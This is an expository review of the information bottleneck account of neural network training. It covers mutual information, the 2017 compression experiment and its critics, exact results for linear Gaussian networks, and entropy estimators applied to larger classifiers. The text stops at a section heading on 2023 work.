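# Testing the information bottleneck account of training in large nonlinear networks, and checking entropy estimators against exact answers

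## What the information bottleneck account says about training, and what must be measured

The information bottleneck account is a theory of how neural networks learn. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the layer before. Training adjusts the weights in those computations until the outputs match the labels of a set of examples. According to the account, the network first fits the labels and then discards much of the information its layers carry about the inputs. Discarding this information is supposed to help the network generalise, which means giving right answers on examples outside its training set.

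The computer scientist Naftali Tishby and several collaborators developed the information bottleneck account between 1999 and 2017. It drew attention because it offered an answer to the old puzzle of why large networks usually do well on new examples even though they have enough weights to memorise their training examples. Testing this answer requires measuring how much information a layer carries about the input, which can rarely be computed exactly in networks of realistic size. Researchers therefore use estimators, which approximate the quantity from samples or from a model of the network.

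### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, written H(T), is the average uncertainty about a variable T. If T takes finitely many values t with probabilities p(t), then

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If X is the roll of a fair four-sided die, each face has probability 1/4, so H(X) is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the face.

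Mutual information, I(X;T), is how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X),

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. Suppose T records only whether the die landed high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2). Someone who knows T still has two faces to choose between, which is one bit of uncertainty, so I(X;T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The second form gives the same answer by a shorter route. T is a fair coin, so H(T) is 1 bit, and the face settles T completely, so H(T|X) is zero. The shortcut works for any discrete T that depends on X without randomness: I(X;T) is then just H(T), and measuring information becomes a matter of measuring entropy.

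Two properties make mutual information attractive for studying networks. Reversibly relabelling a variable does not change its mutual information with another variable, so it does not matter which neuron encodes what. Processing also cannot increase mutual information, so a layer never carries more information about the input than the layer that feeds into it.

For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum, giving the differential entropy, h(T) = −∫ p(t) log p(t) dt. Unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, it can be negative. A variable spread evenly over an interval of length a has differential entropy log a, which is 0 bits when a = 1 and −1 bit when a = 1/2, and which falls without limit as the interval shrinks to a point. Differential entropy therefore cannot be read as a number of yes-or-no questions, but differences between differential entropies are still meaningful, and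 mutual information is such a difference: I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X).

### The bottleneck objective and the information plane

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to summarise a signal X while keeping what bears on some other variable Y. A transcript of speech, for instance, has far lower entropy than the sound and keeps the words. Their proposal was to choose the summary T that minimises

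I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes each bit the summary keeps about X, the second rewards each bit it keeps about Y, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. At β = 0 the best summary does not distinguish between values of X, and raising β favours more detailed summaries.

Suppose the die's label Y is "high" or "low". Keeping the whole face scores 2 − β, and keeping only high-or-low scores 1 − β. Keeping only odd-or-even scores 1, because it retains one bit that carries no information about the label. Keeping nothing scores 0. Lower scores are better, so the high-or-low summary is best for any β above 1, and keeping nothing is best for any β below 1. Keeping the whole face is never best, because its second bit adds no information about the label.

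Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to deep networks. They treated all the activations in a layer (its neurons' outputs) as a single variable T and plotted the layer as a point in the information plane, whose axes are I(X;T) and I(T;Y). Each layer's point traces a path during training.

Tishby and Zaslavsky based their case for compression, meaning a low or falling I(X;T), on a statistical bound. With n training examples, a layer that takes K distinct values can appear to carry more information about the label than it does, by an amount that grows in proportion to K/√n. They took K to be roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), so each extra bit about the input doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as much data. Because the bound covers the worst case, it can reassure us about a compressed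 layer but can't show that an uncompressed one will do badly. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." In *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, Alomrani (2021) points to networks designed to be invertible, which lose no information about the input and still perform very well on real benchmarks. Whether ordinary networks compress, and whether compression helps them, must be measured.

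### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the account on a task small enough to enumerate. Each input was 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which makes 4,096 equally likely patterns. A rule that ignored rotations of the sphere labeled about half the patterns 0 and half 1, with just enough randomness to put I(X;Y) at 0.99 bits. Rotation sorts the patterns into 64 groups, and only the group matters to the label. So at least 6 of the 12 bits in a pattern were irrelevant, and a network could in principle discard them without losing information about the label.

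The network had layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron passed its summed input through an activation function, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 (the last layer used a similar function). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, with no explicit reward for simplicity or compression. To measure information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bins each of the 4,096 patterns fell into, and computed I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the resulting table. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and training sets.

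In the founding experiment, the 50 networks followed very similar paths. Their layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then compressed, losing information about the input, for thousands more. The two phases were clearest in networks trained on 85% of the patterns. Networks trained on only 5% also compressed, but their layers lost label information as they did so, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this overfitting largely to the compression.

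Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, who became the account's best-known critics, separated it into three claims:

1. Deep networks train in two phases, fitting and then compression.
2. The compression causes the good generalisation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that they believed it "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".
3. The compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent.

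Early in training, the updates from different batches of examples mostly point the same way, and the weights drift in that direction. Around epoch 350 in the 2017 experiment, when the training error was already small, the differences between the batches' updates became much larger than their average. From then on the weights diffused more or less at random, constrained only by the need to keep the error low. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this diffusion ends in the most random distribution of weights that the error allows, and that this distribution maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains given the layer. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) has to fall.

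The switch from drift to diffusion coincided with the turn in the information plane. But Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, note that the 2017 paper does not back the explanation with a rigorous derivation, so the explanation rests mostly on the coincidence in timing. Some of the claims could also be true without the others, since a network could compress for reasons unrelated to random batches, or compress without generalising better.

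### Why the true value is infinite, and what analysts do about it

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby needed their bins for a reason that goes deeper than convenience. An ordinary trained network is deterministic: the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose the input X varies continuously and so does the layer T. Given X, the layer sits at a single point, and the differential entropy of a point is minus infinity, as the shrinking interval showed. Then

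I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) = h(T) + ∞ = ∞.

I(X;T) can be infinite because a real number has infinitely many digits, and a layer that responds to every change in the input, however slight, can store the whole input in those digits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem showing that, for tanh and many other common activation functions, I(X;T) is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights, even in layers with far fewer neurons than the input has dimensions.

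If the input has only finitely many possible values, I(X;T) in a tanh network is no longer infinite, but it stays constant during training, which is almost as unhelpful. The 2017 task had 4,096 equally likely input patterns, or 12 bits. Because tanh is strictly increasing, almost any weights send different patterns to different activations, so the exact activations identify the pattern. I(X;T) is therefore 12 bits in every layer at every epoch. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made this point about the 2017 network and showed that the measured curves approach this constant as the bins shrink. The 2017 experiment found a fall in the information in the binned activations, but the network itself does not bin its activations.

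To get a finite number that can move, an analyst has to adopt a noise convention, and there are two in common use. One is binning, which replaces T with the discrete variable Bin(T), so that the mutual information is simply the entropy H(Bin(T)). The other is to pretend that the layer carries some independent random noise Z, usually Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a chosen variance. Once the input is fixed only the noise varies, which gives

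I(X;T+Z) = h(T+Z) − h(Z),

and both terms on the right are finite. The two conventions do much the same job, because each blurs distinctions finer than a certain scale. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, observes that the standard deviation of the noise plays a similar role to the width of the bins. Either way the scale is the analyst's choice, and different choices can produce different trajectories from the same network. The conventions also forfeit one of the properties that made mutual information attractive to begin with: doubling every activation in a layer is perfectly reversible, but it spreads the activations over more bins.

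One can instead change the network. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks that add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output, both during and after training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their networks made about 50 validation errors with or without small amounts of noise. Networks whose neurons have only a few possible states also have finite mutual information. In both cases I(X;T) is a property of the network, but estimating it remains difficult.

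### Why size matters

That problem grows very fast with layer width. With 30 bins per neuron, a pattern can fall into any of 900 cells in a layer of 2 neurons, and any of 30 to the power 10, about 590 trillion, in a layer of 10. The 2017 experiment avoided the problem by running every possible input through the network, so its values of I(X;T) were exact, given the bins.

Nobody can enumerate all possible photographs, so a researcher takes a sample of N of them, perhaps 10,000, and estimates the entropy by counting how many fall into each cell. This estimate cannot exceed log N, which is about 13.3 bits for 10,000 images. Once the cells vastly outnumber the samples, nearly every sample has a cell to itself, and the estimate stays near log N regardless of what the network is doing. Geiger describes this happening in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The failure is easy to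 misread because a flat line at the maximum looks just like the result for a network that does not compress.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, worked out the limits for neurons with only two states, which is about the easiest case. They estimate that the roughly 800 samples usually set aside for measurement on the 2017 task are enough for a layer of 7 such neurons, and that 10,000 are enough for 10. They also tested the counting method on simulated strings of independent coin flips, whose true entropy is easy to calculate. With 1,000 samples, the estimates began to fall short at 7 or 8 coins and levelled off near 10 bits, while the true entropy of 20 fair coins is 20 bits.

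Adding noise instead of binning does not avoid this problem. Goldfeld and colleagues explain that any good estimator of a noisy layer's entropy needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In one of their experiments, their theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples to get within about 0.8 nats. The guarantee is conservative, and in practice they found that 4 million samples gave a stable estimate. But layers in modern networks have thousands of neurons, and exponential growth soon outweighs a thousandfold reduction.

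Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not attempt the measurement at scale. On MNIST they checked only that the gradients switch from drift to diffusion, and inferred that compression would follow. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Yu and colleagues applied a new estimator to convolutional networks in 2020 and reported that it did not scale to the widths of VGG and ResNet, two standard families of image classifier. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings about compression to the difficulty of estimation. Nothnagel and Geiger still describe the evidence for a compression phase as inconclusive.

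When researchers can't check an estimator on the network of interest, they can still check it on an exact benchmark, a case whose true entropy or mutual information is known. The coin flips are a toy example, and the main one in this literature is a linear network with Gaussian inputs, for which an exact formula exists. Researchers disagree about what such checks can establish for large nonlinear networks. Some, following Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, expect that good enough estimators can measure compression in large classifiers. Saxe and colleagues think that measured compression in a deterministic network largely reflects the analyst's choice of bins or noise, a problem that better estimators would not fix. Others would rather test the account in nonlinear networks designed so that theorists can calculate the entropy.

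## Exact mutual information in linear networks with Gaussian inputs

A linear network has no activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix. Such a network classifies photographs poorly, but it is a convenient test case because when the inputs are Gaussian, every layer is Gaussian too. An exact formula then gives the information a layer carries about the input from the weights, without sampling.

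### Deriving the formula

Let X be a list of Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. (Σ is a matrix here, not a sum.) Let W be the product of all the weight matrices up to the layer of interest, so that the layer's activations are WX. Without a noise convention I(X;WX) would be infinite, so let Z be independent Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² for every neuron:

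T = WX + Z.

Sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so T is Gaussian. The signal WX has covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The noise has covariance σ²I, where I on its own is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The signal and noise are independent, so the covariance of T is the sum of theirs, WΣWᵀ + σ²I.

The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its covariance. For a single variable with mean zero and variance v, the negative logarithm of the density at t is ½ log(2πv) + t²/(2v), in nats. Differential entropy is the average of this quantity. Since t² averages to v, the second term averages to ½, and the total is ½ log(2πev). For d variables, we can rotate the axes until the variables are independent and then add their entropies. The product of the variances along the rotated axes is the determinant of the covariance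 matrix, so the entropy is ½ log((2πe)ᵈ det(covariance)).

What remains is to subtract the entropy of the noise from the entropy of T. The factors of 2πe cancel, leaving

I(X;T) = h(T) − h(Z) = ½ log det(I + WΣWᵀ/σ²).

The formula becomes easier to read when the inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated and each with variance 1. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The stretch factors s₁, s₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values. Rotating white inputs or equal noise changes nothing, so only the stretches matter:

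I(X;T) = ½ log(1 + s₁²/σ²) + ½ log(1 + s₂²/σ²) + …

Each direction of the input contributes separately to the mutual information, according to how strong its signal is relative to the noise. A direction with singular value 0 contributes nothing. Once a singular value is well above the noise, doubling it adds about one bit. For very wide networks, *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the same result as an average over the distribution of squared singular values.

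Saxe and colleagues omit the factor of ½ from the formula in their main text but include it in their appendix. Omitting it doubles every value but doesn't change whether the values rise or fall. Both versions also leave out the input covariance, although each input in their experiments has a variance of 1/100. Using the printed formula as written is therefore equivalent to assuming noise with a hundredth of the stated variance.

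### Losing a direction while gaining information

Suppose there are two white inputs and σ² = 1. A layer with singular values 2 and 0.5 carries ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits about one direction and ½ log₂ 1.25 = 0.16 bits about the other, or 1.32 bits in total.

Now suppose training changes the singular values to 3 and 0. The layer loses all information about the weaker direction, and later layers cannot recover it. But the stronger direction now carries ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, so I(X;T) has gone up and the information plane shows no compression.

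If training instead leaves the singular values at 1.5 and 0, the total falls to 0.85 bits. A linear network can therefore compress without a nonlinear activation function. Whether it does depends on how the weights change during training.

### Training a linear student

Saxe and colleagues studied linear networks because they suspected that the activation function caused the compression in the 2017 experiment. A linear network rules out that cause, but it could still compress if its neurons became highly correlated or if a layer stopped passing on irrelevant directions of the input.

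Their set-up came from *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017). A "teacher", a fixed linear map with random weights, turns each Gaussian input into a single number and adds noise. A "student" network then trains on the resulting examples. Because the experimenters know the teacher's rule, they can calculate I(X;T), I(T;Y) and the student's error on new examples exactly.

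In the main experiment, the student had 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output. It trained by full-batch gradient descent on 100 examples, using all of them in each update. The signal-to-noise ratio was 1, so the teacher's rule and noise contributed about equally to the variance of the labels. To calculate the information, Saxe and colleagues assumed additional noise of variance 1 in the hidden layer, but this noise was not used in training. The hidden layer showed no compression, yet the student generalised well and showed little overtraining (a rise in test error after an initial fall). A deeper student, with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, did not compress either.

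Another student with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, trained on random batches of five examples, overtrained badly. Its I(X;T) didn't fall either, although its hidden layer lost information about the label as the student overtrained. Saxe and colleagues concluded that networks with the same information dynamics can generalise well or badly.

Comparing these two students does not isolate the cause of overtraining. Saxe and colleagues attribute the overtraining to having as many examples as inputs, which Advani and Saxe had found to be the worst case. But the paper reports 100 inputs and 100 examples for both students, so the difference between them must have another cause, perhaps the noise in the labels or the length of training.

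The mathematics supports their conclusion better than the comparison does. Advani and Saxe solved the case of a student with a single layer of weights. If the weights start at zero, the weight along direction i of the training inputs at time t is

wᵢ(t) = (w̄ᵢ + εᵢ/√vᵢ)(1 − e^(−vᵢt/τ)).

Here w̄ᵢ is the teacher's weight along direction i, εᵢ is the label noise along that direction, vᵢ measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and τ sets the speed of learning. The student ends up with the teacher's weight plus an error of εᵢ/√vᵢ. This error tends to be largest along directions in which the inputs barely vary, and the student learns those directions last. When there are as many examples as inputs, some of the vᵢ are arbitrarily close to zero. With half or twice as many examples, a gap separates zero from the smallest nonzero vᵢ, and overtraining is much milder.

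The last factor in the equation only grows, so no weight ever shrinks. The output's information about the input, I(X;T), therefore rises both while the student is learning the rule and while it is learning the noise, so the rise doesn't show which one the student is learning. Training never removes any of this information, but stopping early leaves the student with less of it and often with a lower test error, which fits Tishby and Zaslavsky's worry that extra input information makes overfitting more likely.

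Saxe and colleagues also used linear networks to test the claim that random batches cause compression. Full-batch and stochastic training produced similar paths in the information plane. They then trained a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output on 100 examples. Its gradients went through the same switch from drift to diffusion that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported, but its weights grew, which rules out compression in a network this small. The switch occurs because small weights all need to grow at first, so the gradients from different examples point in the same direction. Near the minimum, the average gradient is close to zero, but the gradients from individual examples still point in different directions.

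Gabrié and colleagues saw I(X;T) keep rising in a much larger linear student, with 1,500 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,500 neurons and four outputs. Training could change only the stretches in the hidden layers, not the rotations. This student had plenty of data, as their experiments typically used a few hundred examples per input. It generalised almost perfectly, with a best error of 0.00474 on the training set and 0.00479 on the test set.

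### What small initial weights contribute

Much of this behaviour follows from how the networks start. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network with one hidden layer learns from white inputs. For suitably aligned starting weights, the network splits into directions that learn independently. Let a be the strength of the first layer's weights along one of these directions, b the strength of the second layer's, and c the strength of the correlation between that direction and the desired output. Gradient descent then gives

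τ da/dt = b(c − ab) and τ db/dt = a(c − ab).

The product ab moves steadily towards c and stops there. If a and b start small and equal, both rise along an S-shaped curve, and directions with a stronger correlation rise sooner. Simulations that start from small random weights follow these curves closely.

The values of a are the first layer's singular values. Along every relevant direction they can only rise, and the information rises with them. Along an irrelevant direction, where c = 0, the weights shrink, but little information is lost because a starting value of 0.01 carries only about 0.00007 bits when σ² = 1. These conditions almost guarantee mathematically that an experiment will find no compression. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) makes the broader point that a network that starts with little information about the input or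 the label has to gain information about both as it trains.

The same equations produce compression when the weights start large. Suppose one direction is relevant, with c = 1, the other is irrelevant, and a and b start at 2 in both. The hidden layer starts with 2.32 bits of information about the input. Along the relevant direction, ab must fall from 4 to 1, so a falls to 1, while along the irrelevant direction a decays towards 0. The layer ends with 0.5 bits, having lost nearly four fifths of its information without a saturating activation function or random batches.

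Even then, the hidden layer can keep information that does not affect the network's output. Gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant along each direction. If the irrelevant direction starts with a = 2 and b = 1, training drives b to 0 but leaves a at √3. The later layer then removes that direction from the output, but the hidden layer still carries exactly 1 bit about it.

Large initial weights hurt generalisation when data are scarce. With 50 examples and 100 inputs, the examples don't vary along half of the directions, so gradient descent never changes the weights there. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace. The student's initial random weights in this subspace permanently add to its error on new examples. Small initial weights reduce this error, and they also make it very unlikely that anyone will observe compression.

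### What white inputs contribute

In Saxe and colleagues' main experiments, every input has the same variance and the teacher's weights are independent, so no part of the input holds more information than any other part of the same size. They acknowledge that real tasks may differ, for example if the inputs that vary most are also the most relevant, and that they did not investigate this. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) also notes that research on exact learning dynamics has concentrated on white inputs.

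The choice matters because, with unequal variances, a layer can carry a lot of information through small weights. Suppose an irrelevant input has variance 100 and a relevant one has variance 1, each reaches its own hidden neuron through a weight of 0.1, and σ² is again 1. The layer starts with 0.5 bits about the irrelevant input and less than 0.01 bits about the relevant one. If training removes the irrelevant input, I(X;T) will fall overall unless the relevant weight grows to slightly more than 1. Photographs resemble this example more than they resemble white noise, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a few broad patterns account for much of the variance. So the finding that linear students don't compress on white inputs is weak evidence about how they would behave on images.

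Saxe and colleagues did try one task in which the teacher used only 30 of the 100 inputs, so the other 70 were worth discarding. I(X;T) for the whole input again showed no compression. Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. It fell while the student was still fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards.

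The result partly supports the bottleneck account. Good generalisation on this task requires ignoring the distractors, and the student's hidden layer did lose information about them. But the loss did not occur when a two-phase theory predicts, and it did not appear in the total mutual information, just as in the example where the singular values changed from 2 and 0.5 to 3 and 0.

The student also may not have discarded anything. When we measure mutual information with one part of the input, the rest of the input counts as noise, so the measure can fall because the rest has grown stronger. For example, a single neuron that receives an irrelevant input with weight 1 and a relevant input with weight 0 carries 0.5 bits about the irrelevant input. If the relevant weight grows to 3, that figure drops to 0.07 bits, although the irrelevant weight hasn't changed. A wide layer could avoid this by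 keeping the two signals in separate neurons. However, Advani and Saxe's analysis suggests that a deep linear student with one output and small initial weights passes on little more than a single mixture of its inputs, and in such a mixture a strong signal does obscure a weaker one.

### The best possible summary

How much information a layer should keep is a separate question from how much it does keep, and it has an exact answer for Gaussian variables. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) derives the summary T that minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) when X and Y are jointly Gaussian. The best summary is a noisy linear layer, T = AX + Z, so a linear network could in principle reach it.

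The solution ranks directions of the input X by how relevant they are to the label Y. Learning Y shrinks the covariance of X from Σ to the conditional covariance Σ_X|Y. The directions are the left eigenvectors of Σ_X|Y Σ⁻¹, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the fraction of the variance along its direction that remains once Y is known. An eigenvalue of 1 means that the direction is irrelevant to Y, and an eigenvalue near 0 means that Y almost determines X along that direction.

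The best summary leaves out direction i entirely until β passes the threshold 1/(1 − λᵢ). Beyond the threshold, the corresponding row of A is the eigenvector multiplied by

αᵢ = √((β(1 − λᵢ) − 1)/(λᵢrᵢ)),

where rᵢ is the variance of X along the eigenvector. (The restatement in Goldfeld and Polyanskiy omits the square root.) Substituting these weights into the formula for I(X;T) shows that each included direction contributes

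½ log((β − 1)(1 − λᵢ)/λᵢ),

which is zero at the threshold and grows from there. Chechik and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As β increases, the summary takes in new directions at 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10. In another of their examples the label is only weakly related to the input, with an eigenvalue of 0.95 and a threshold of 20, so at β = 15 the best summary is still to keep nothing.

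Plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T) for every β traces a curve in the information plane, and no summary of any kind can lie above it. The slope at each point is 1/β. The curve is steepest at the origin and flattens as I(T;Y) approaches I(X;Y), so each further bit about the input adds less information about the label.

When the label is a single number, only one eigenvalue can be below 1. The ideal hidden layer for Saxe and colleagues' student therefore keeps one direction out of 100, the one the teacher uses, and drops the other 99. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 the eigenvalue is about ½, and the input and the label share only about half a bit. In bits, the curve is

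I(T;Y) = I(X;T) − ½ log₂(½ + ½ · 2^(2I(X;T))).

One bit about the input buys at most 0.34 bits about the label, and two bits buy at most 0.46.

The three layers from the worked example show what the curve adds. Suppose that only the first of the two directions is relevant, with eigenvalue ½.

| Singular values | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Highest possible I(T;Y) for that I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
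| 2 and 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.66 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 and 0 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The layer with singular values 2 and 0.5 falls slightly below the curve because 0.16 bits of its I(X;T) come from the irrelevant direction. The other two layers are on the curve, at β = 11 and β = 4.25. A network whose singular values changed from 2 and 0.5 to 3 and 0 would therefore reach a bottleneck optimum while its I(X;T) rose. Compression and efficiency are thus separate, and a layer's distance below the curve measures wasted information better than whether I(X;T) rises or falls. Its position along the curve is less informative because it depends on the noise the analyst assumes.

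Saxe and colleagues pointed out that the curve was available for their experiments but did not make the comparison, so their results don't show whether the students approached it. If a student with small initial weights does pass on little more than one mixture of its inputs, it learns the task largely by turning that mixture towards the teacher's direction. A student that succeeded would finish near the curve without ever compressing, while one that overfitted would finish further below it.

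The comparison requires Gaussian inputs and labels and their true covariances. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, extended the exact solution to measures of dependence other than mutual information, but still for Gaussian variables. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy think the bottleneck problem seems impossible to solve for complicated distributions, even numerically, and is harder still with only samples.

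## The view that compression can be measured in large classifiers

Mutual information can be calculated exactly in linear networks, but these networks are not used in practice to recognise photographs. Supporters of the information bottleneck account have built better estimators to try to find out whether ordinary classifiers compress. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis under Tishby, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), restated the account and made calculating mutual information in large networks one of its main research questions.

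The best-known evidence against the account came from Saxe and colleagues, who repeated the 2017 experiment with ReLU instead of tanh as the activation function and found no compression. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and it is much more common than tanh in modern image classifiers. But this result also depended on an estimator, which may have been too crude to detect compression. The strongest case for the account is that researchers using suitable estimators have found compression without tanh and in networks of practical size, and that there is now a proof that discarding irrelevant information can help generalisation.

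### 2019: bins and noise that adapt to the layer

ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so an analyst who bins them must choose where the bins end. Saxe and colleagues used equal-width bins from zero to the largest activation that any ReLU neuron reached during training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If all layers and epochs share the same bins, a layer's activations can be so small that they all fall in the lowest bin, which makes the estimated mutual information zero regardless of what the layer encodes.

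To address this, they reset the bins for each layer at each epoch so that every bin holds the same number of distinct activation values. The estimate then depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. This restores part of the invariance that fixed bins lose. They also adapted the other noise convention by making the added noise grow with the layer's largest activation.

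Adaptive noise can turn a measured rise in information into a fall. In the previous section, a linear layer's singular values went from 2 and 0.5 to 3 and 0, and its information about the input rose from 1.32 to 1.66 bits with the noise variance fixed at 1. If the standard deviation of the noise instead grows in proportion to the stronger signal, the variance rises to 2.25 and the information falls to 1.16 bits. Chelombiev and colleagues scaled the variance, rather than the standard deviation, in proportion to the largest activation. This weaker correction gives a small rise in the example, to 1.40 bits. Supporters of adaptive noise can argue that it is fairer than fixed noise because a later layer can undo any change of scale.

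Chelombiev and colleagues applied both estimators to the 12-digit task from 2017, training 50 networks from different random weights for each activation function. The ReLU networks behaved very differently depending on their starting weights. Some compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers barely moved. The average over all 50 was nearly flat. Three other functions with no upper limit, ELU, Swish and centered softplus, produced compression on average, although less than tanh, so compression doesn't require an upper limit. However, all three functions flatten out for very negative inputs, so the experiment doesn't rule out flattening as a cause.

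L2 regularisation, a common technique that penalises large weights, produced the result most favourable to the account. It made the ReLU networks compress strongly late in training, when networks without it usually start to overfit. The regularised networks' test accuracy kept rising. Smaller weights would reduce the information under any fixed noise, but the adaptive estimators correct for much of the overall scale, so shrinkage alone does not obviously explain the compression.

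The link with generalisation was weaker than the account requires. Chelombiev and colleagues scored each network by how far I(X;T) ended below its peak. The scores for hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy, but the score for the output layer did. An output layer that confidently sorts inputs into two equal classes carries about one bit whatever happened in earlier layers, so a correlation there is weak support for a theory about hidden layers. Chelombiev and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not derived their estimators rigorously and that their networks were very small.

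### 2019 to 2023: entropy from similarities between images

Adaptive bins don't solve the problem of width, since a wide layer still has far more combinations of bins than anyone has images. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, avoided both counting and density estimation. They fed the network a batch of 100 images and compared the layer's activations for every pair. If images i and j produce activations tᵢ and tⱼ, their similarity is

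Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²/w²),

which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for activations much further apart than the width w. Dividing this 100-by-100 table by 100 gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, like probabilities. The entropy is then

S = −Σ λ log₂ λ.

If every image produces the same activations, one eigenvalue is 1 and S is 0. If all 100 are far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/100 and S is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Ten equal, tight clusters give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. So S is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups the layer separates the images into at the scale w. Wickstrøm and colleagues computed a joint entropy for the input and the layer by multiplying the two similarity tables entry by entry and rescaling the result. The mutual information is S(X) + S(T) − S(X,T). The number of neurons affects only the distances, so the calculation works for a layer of any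 size.

This quantity is a matrix version of Rényi's entropy, a family of measures that includes the Shannon entropy defined earlier. An older version by Yu and colleagues made a separate table for each channel of a convolutional layer (the output of one filter) and multiplied the tables together. With hundreds of channels, the products shrink towards zero. Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou (2020), in *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization*, found that the older version's estimates for VGG-16, which has up to 512 channels in a layer, violated the rule that processing cannot increase information. Wickstrøm and colleagues instead treated all the channels as one long list of activations, which is mathematically equivalent when every channel has the same width w but avoids the vanishing products. They returned to the method in *Analysis of Deep Convolutional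 Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* (2023). According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, the new method's estimates followed the rule in all but one layer of VGG-16.

The 2019 work by Wickstrøm and colleagues was the first information plane analysis of a network as large as VGG16. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the training images, several layers fitted and then compressed, much as in the 2017 experiment. On the test images, the fitting was still clear, but only the output layer compressed.

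The difference is awkward for the account, in which compression is a cause of good performance on new examples. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggested that compression may instead be associated with overfitting. In a smaller network, they checked when training would have ended under early stopping, a standard precaution against overfitting that halts training once performance on held-out examples stops improving. With only a short wait allowed for further improvement, training would have ended before compression began. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already attributed overfitting to compression, but only in the networks they trained on 5% of the patterns.

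The estimates also depend on w. For each layer, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the value that made the similarity table best match a table of which images share a label, reasoning that a good table should reveal the classes. But a table that matches ten equal classes perfectly has an entropy of about 3.32 bits. As a network learns to separate the classes, the estimate could fall towards this figure even if the layer still distinguishes the images within each class at a finer scale. The fall would reflect a real change in the layer's geometry, but not necessarily a loss of information in Shannon's sense.

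### 2023: compressing the data before measuring

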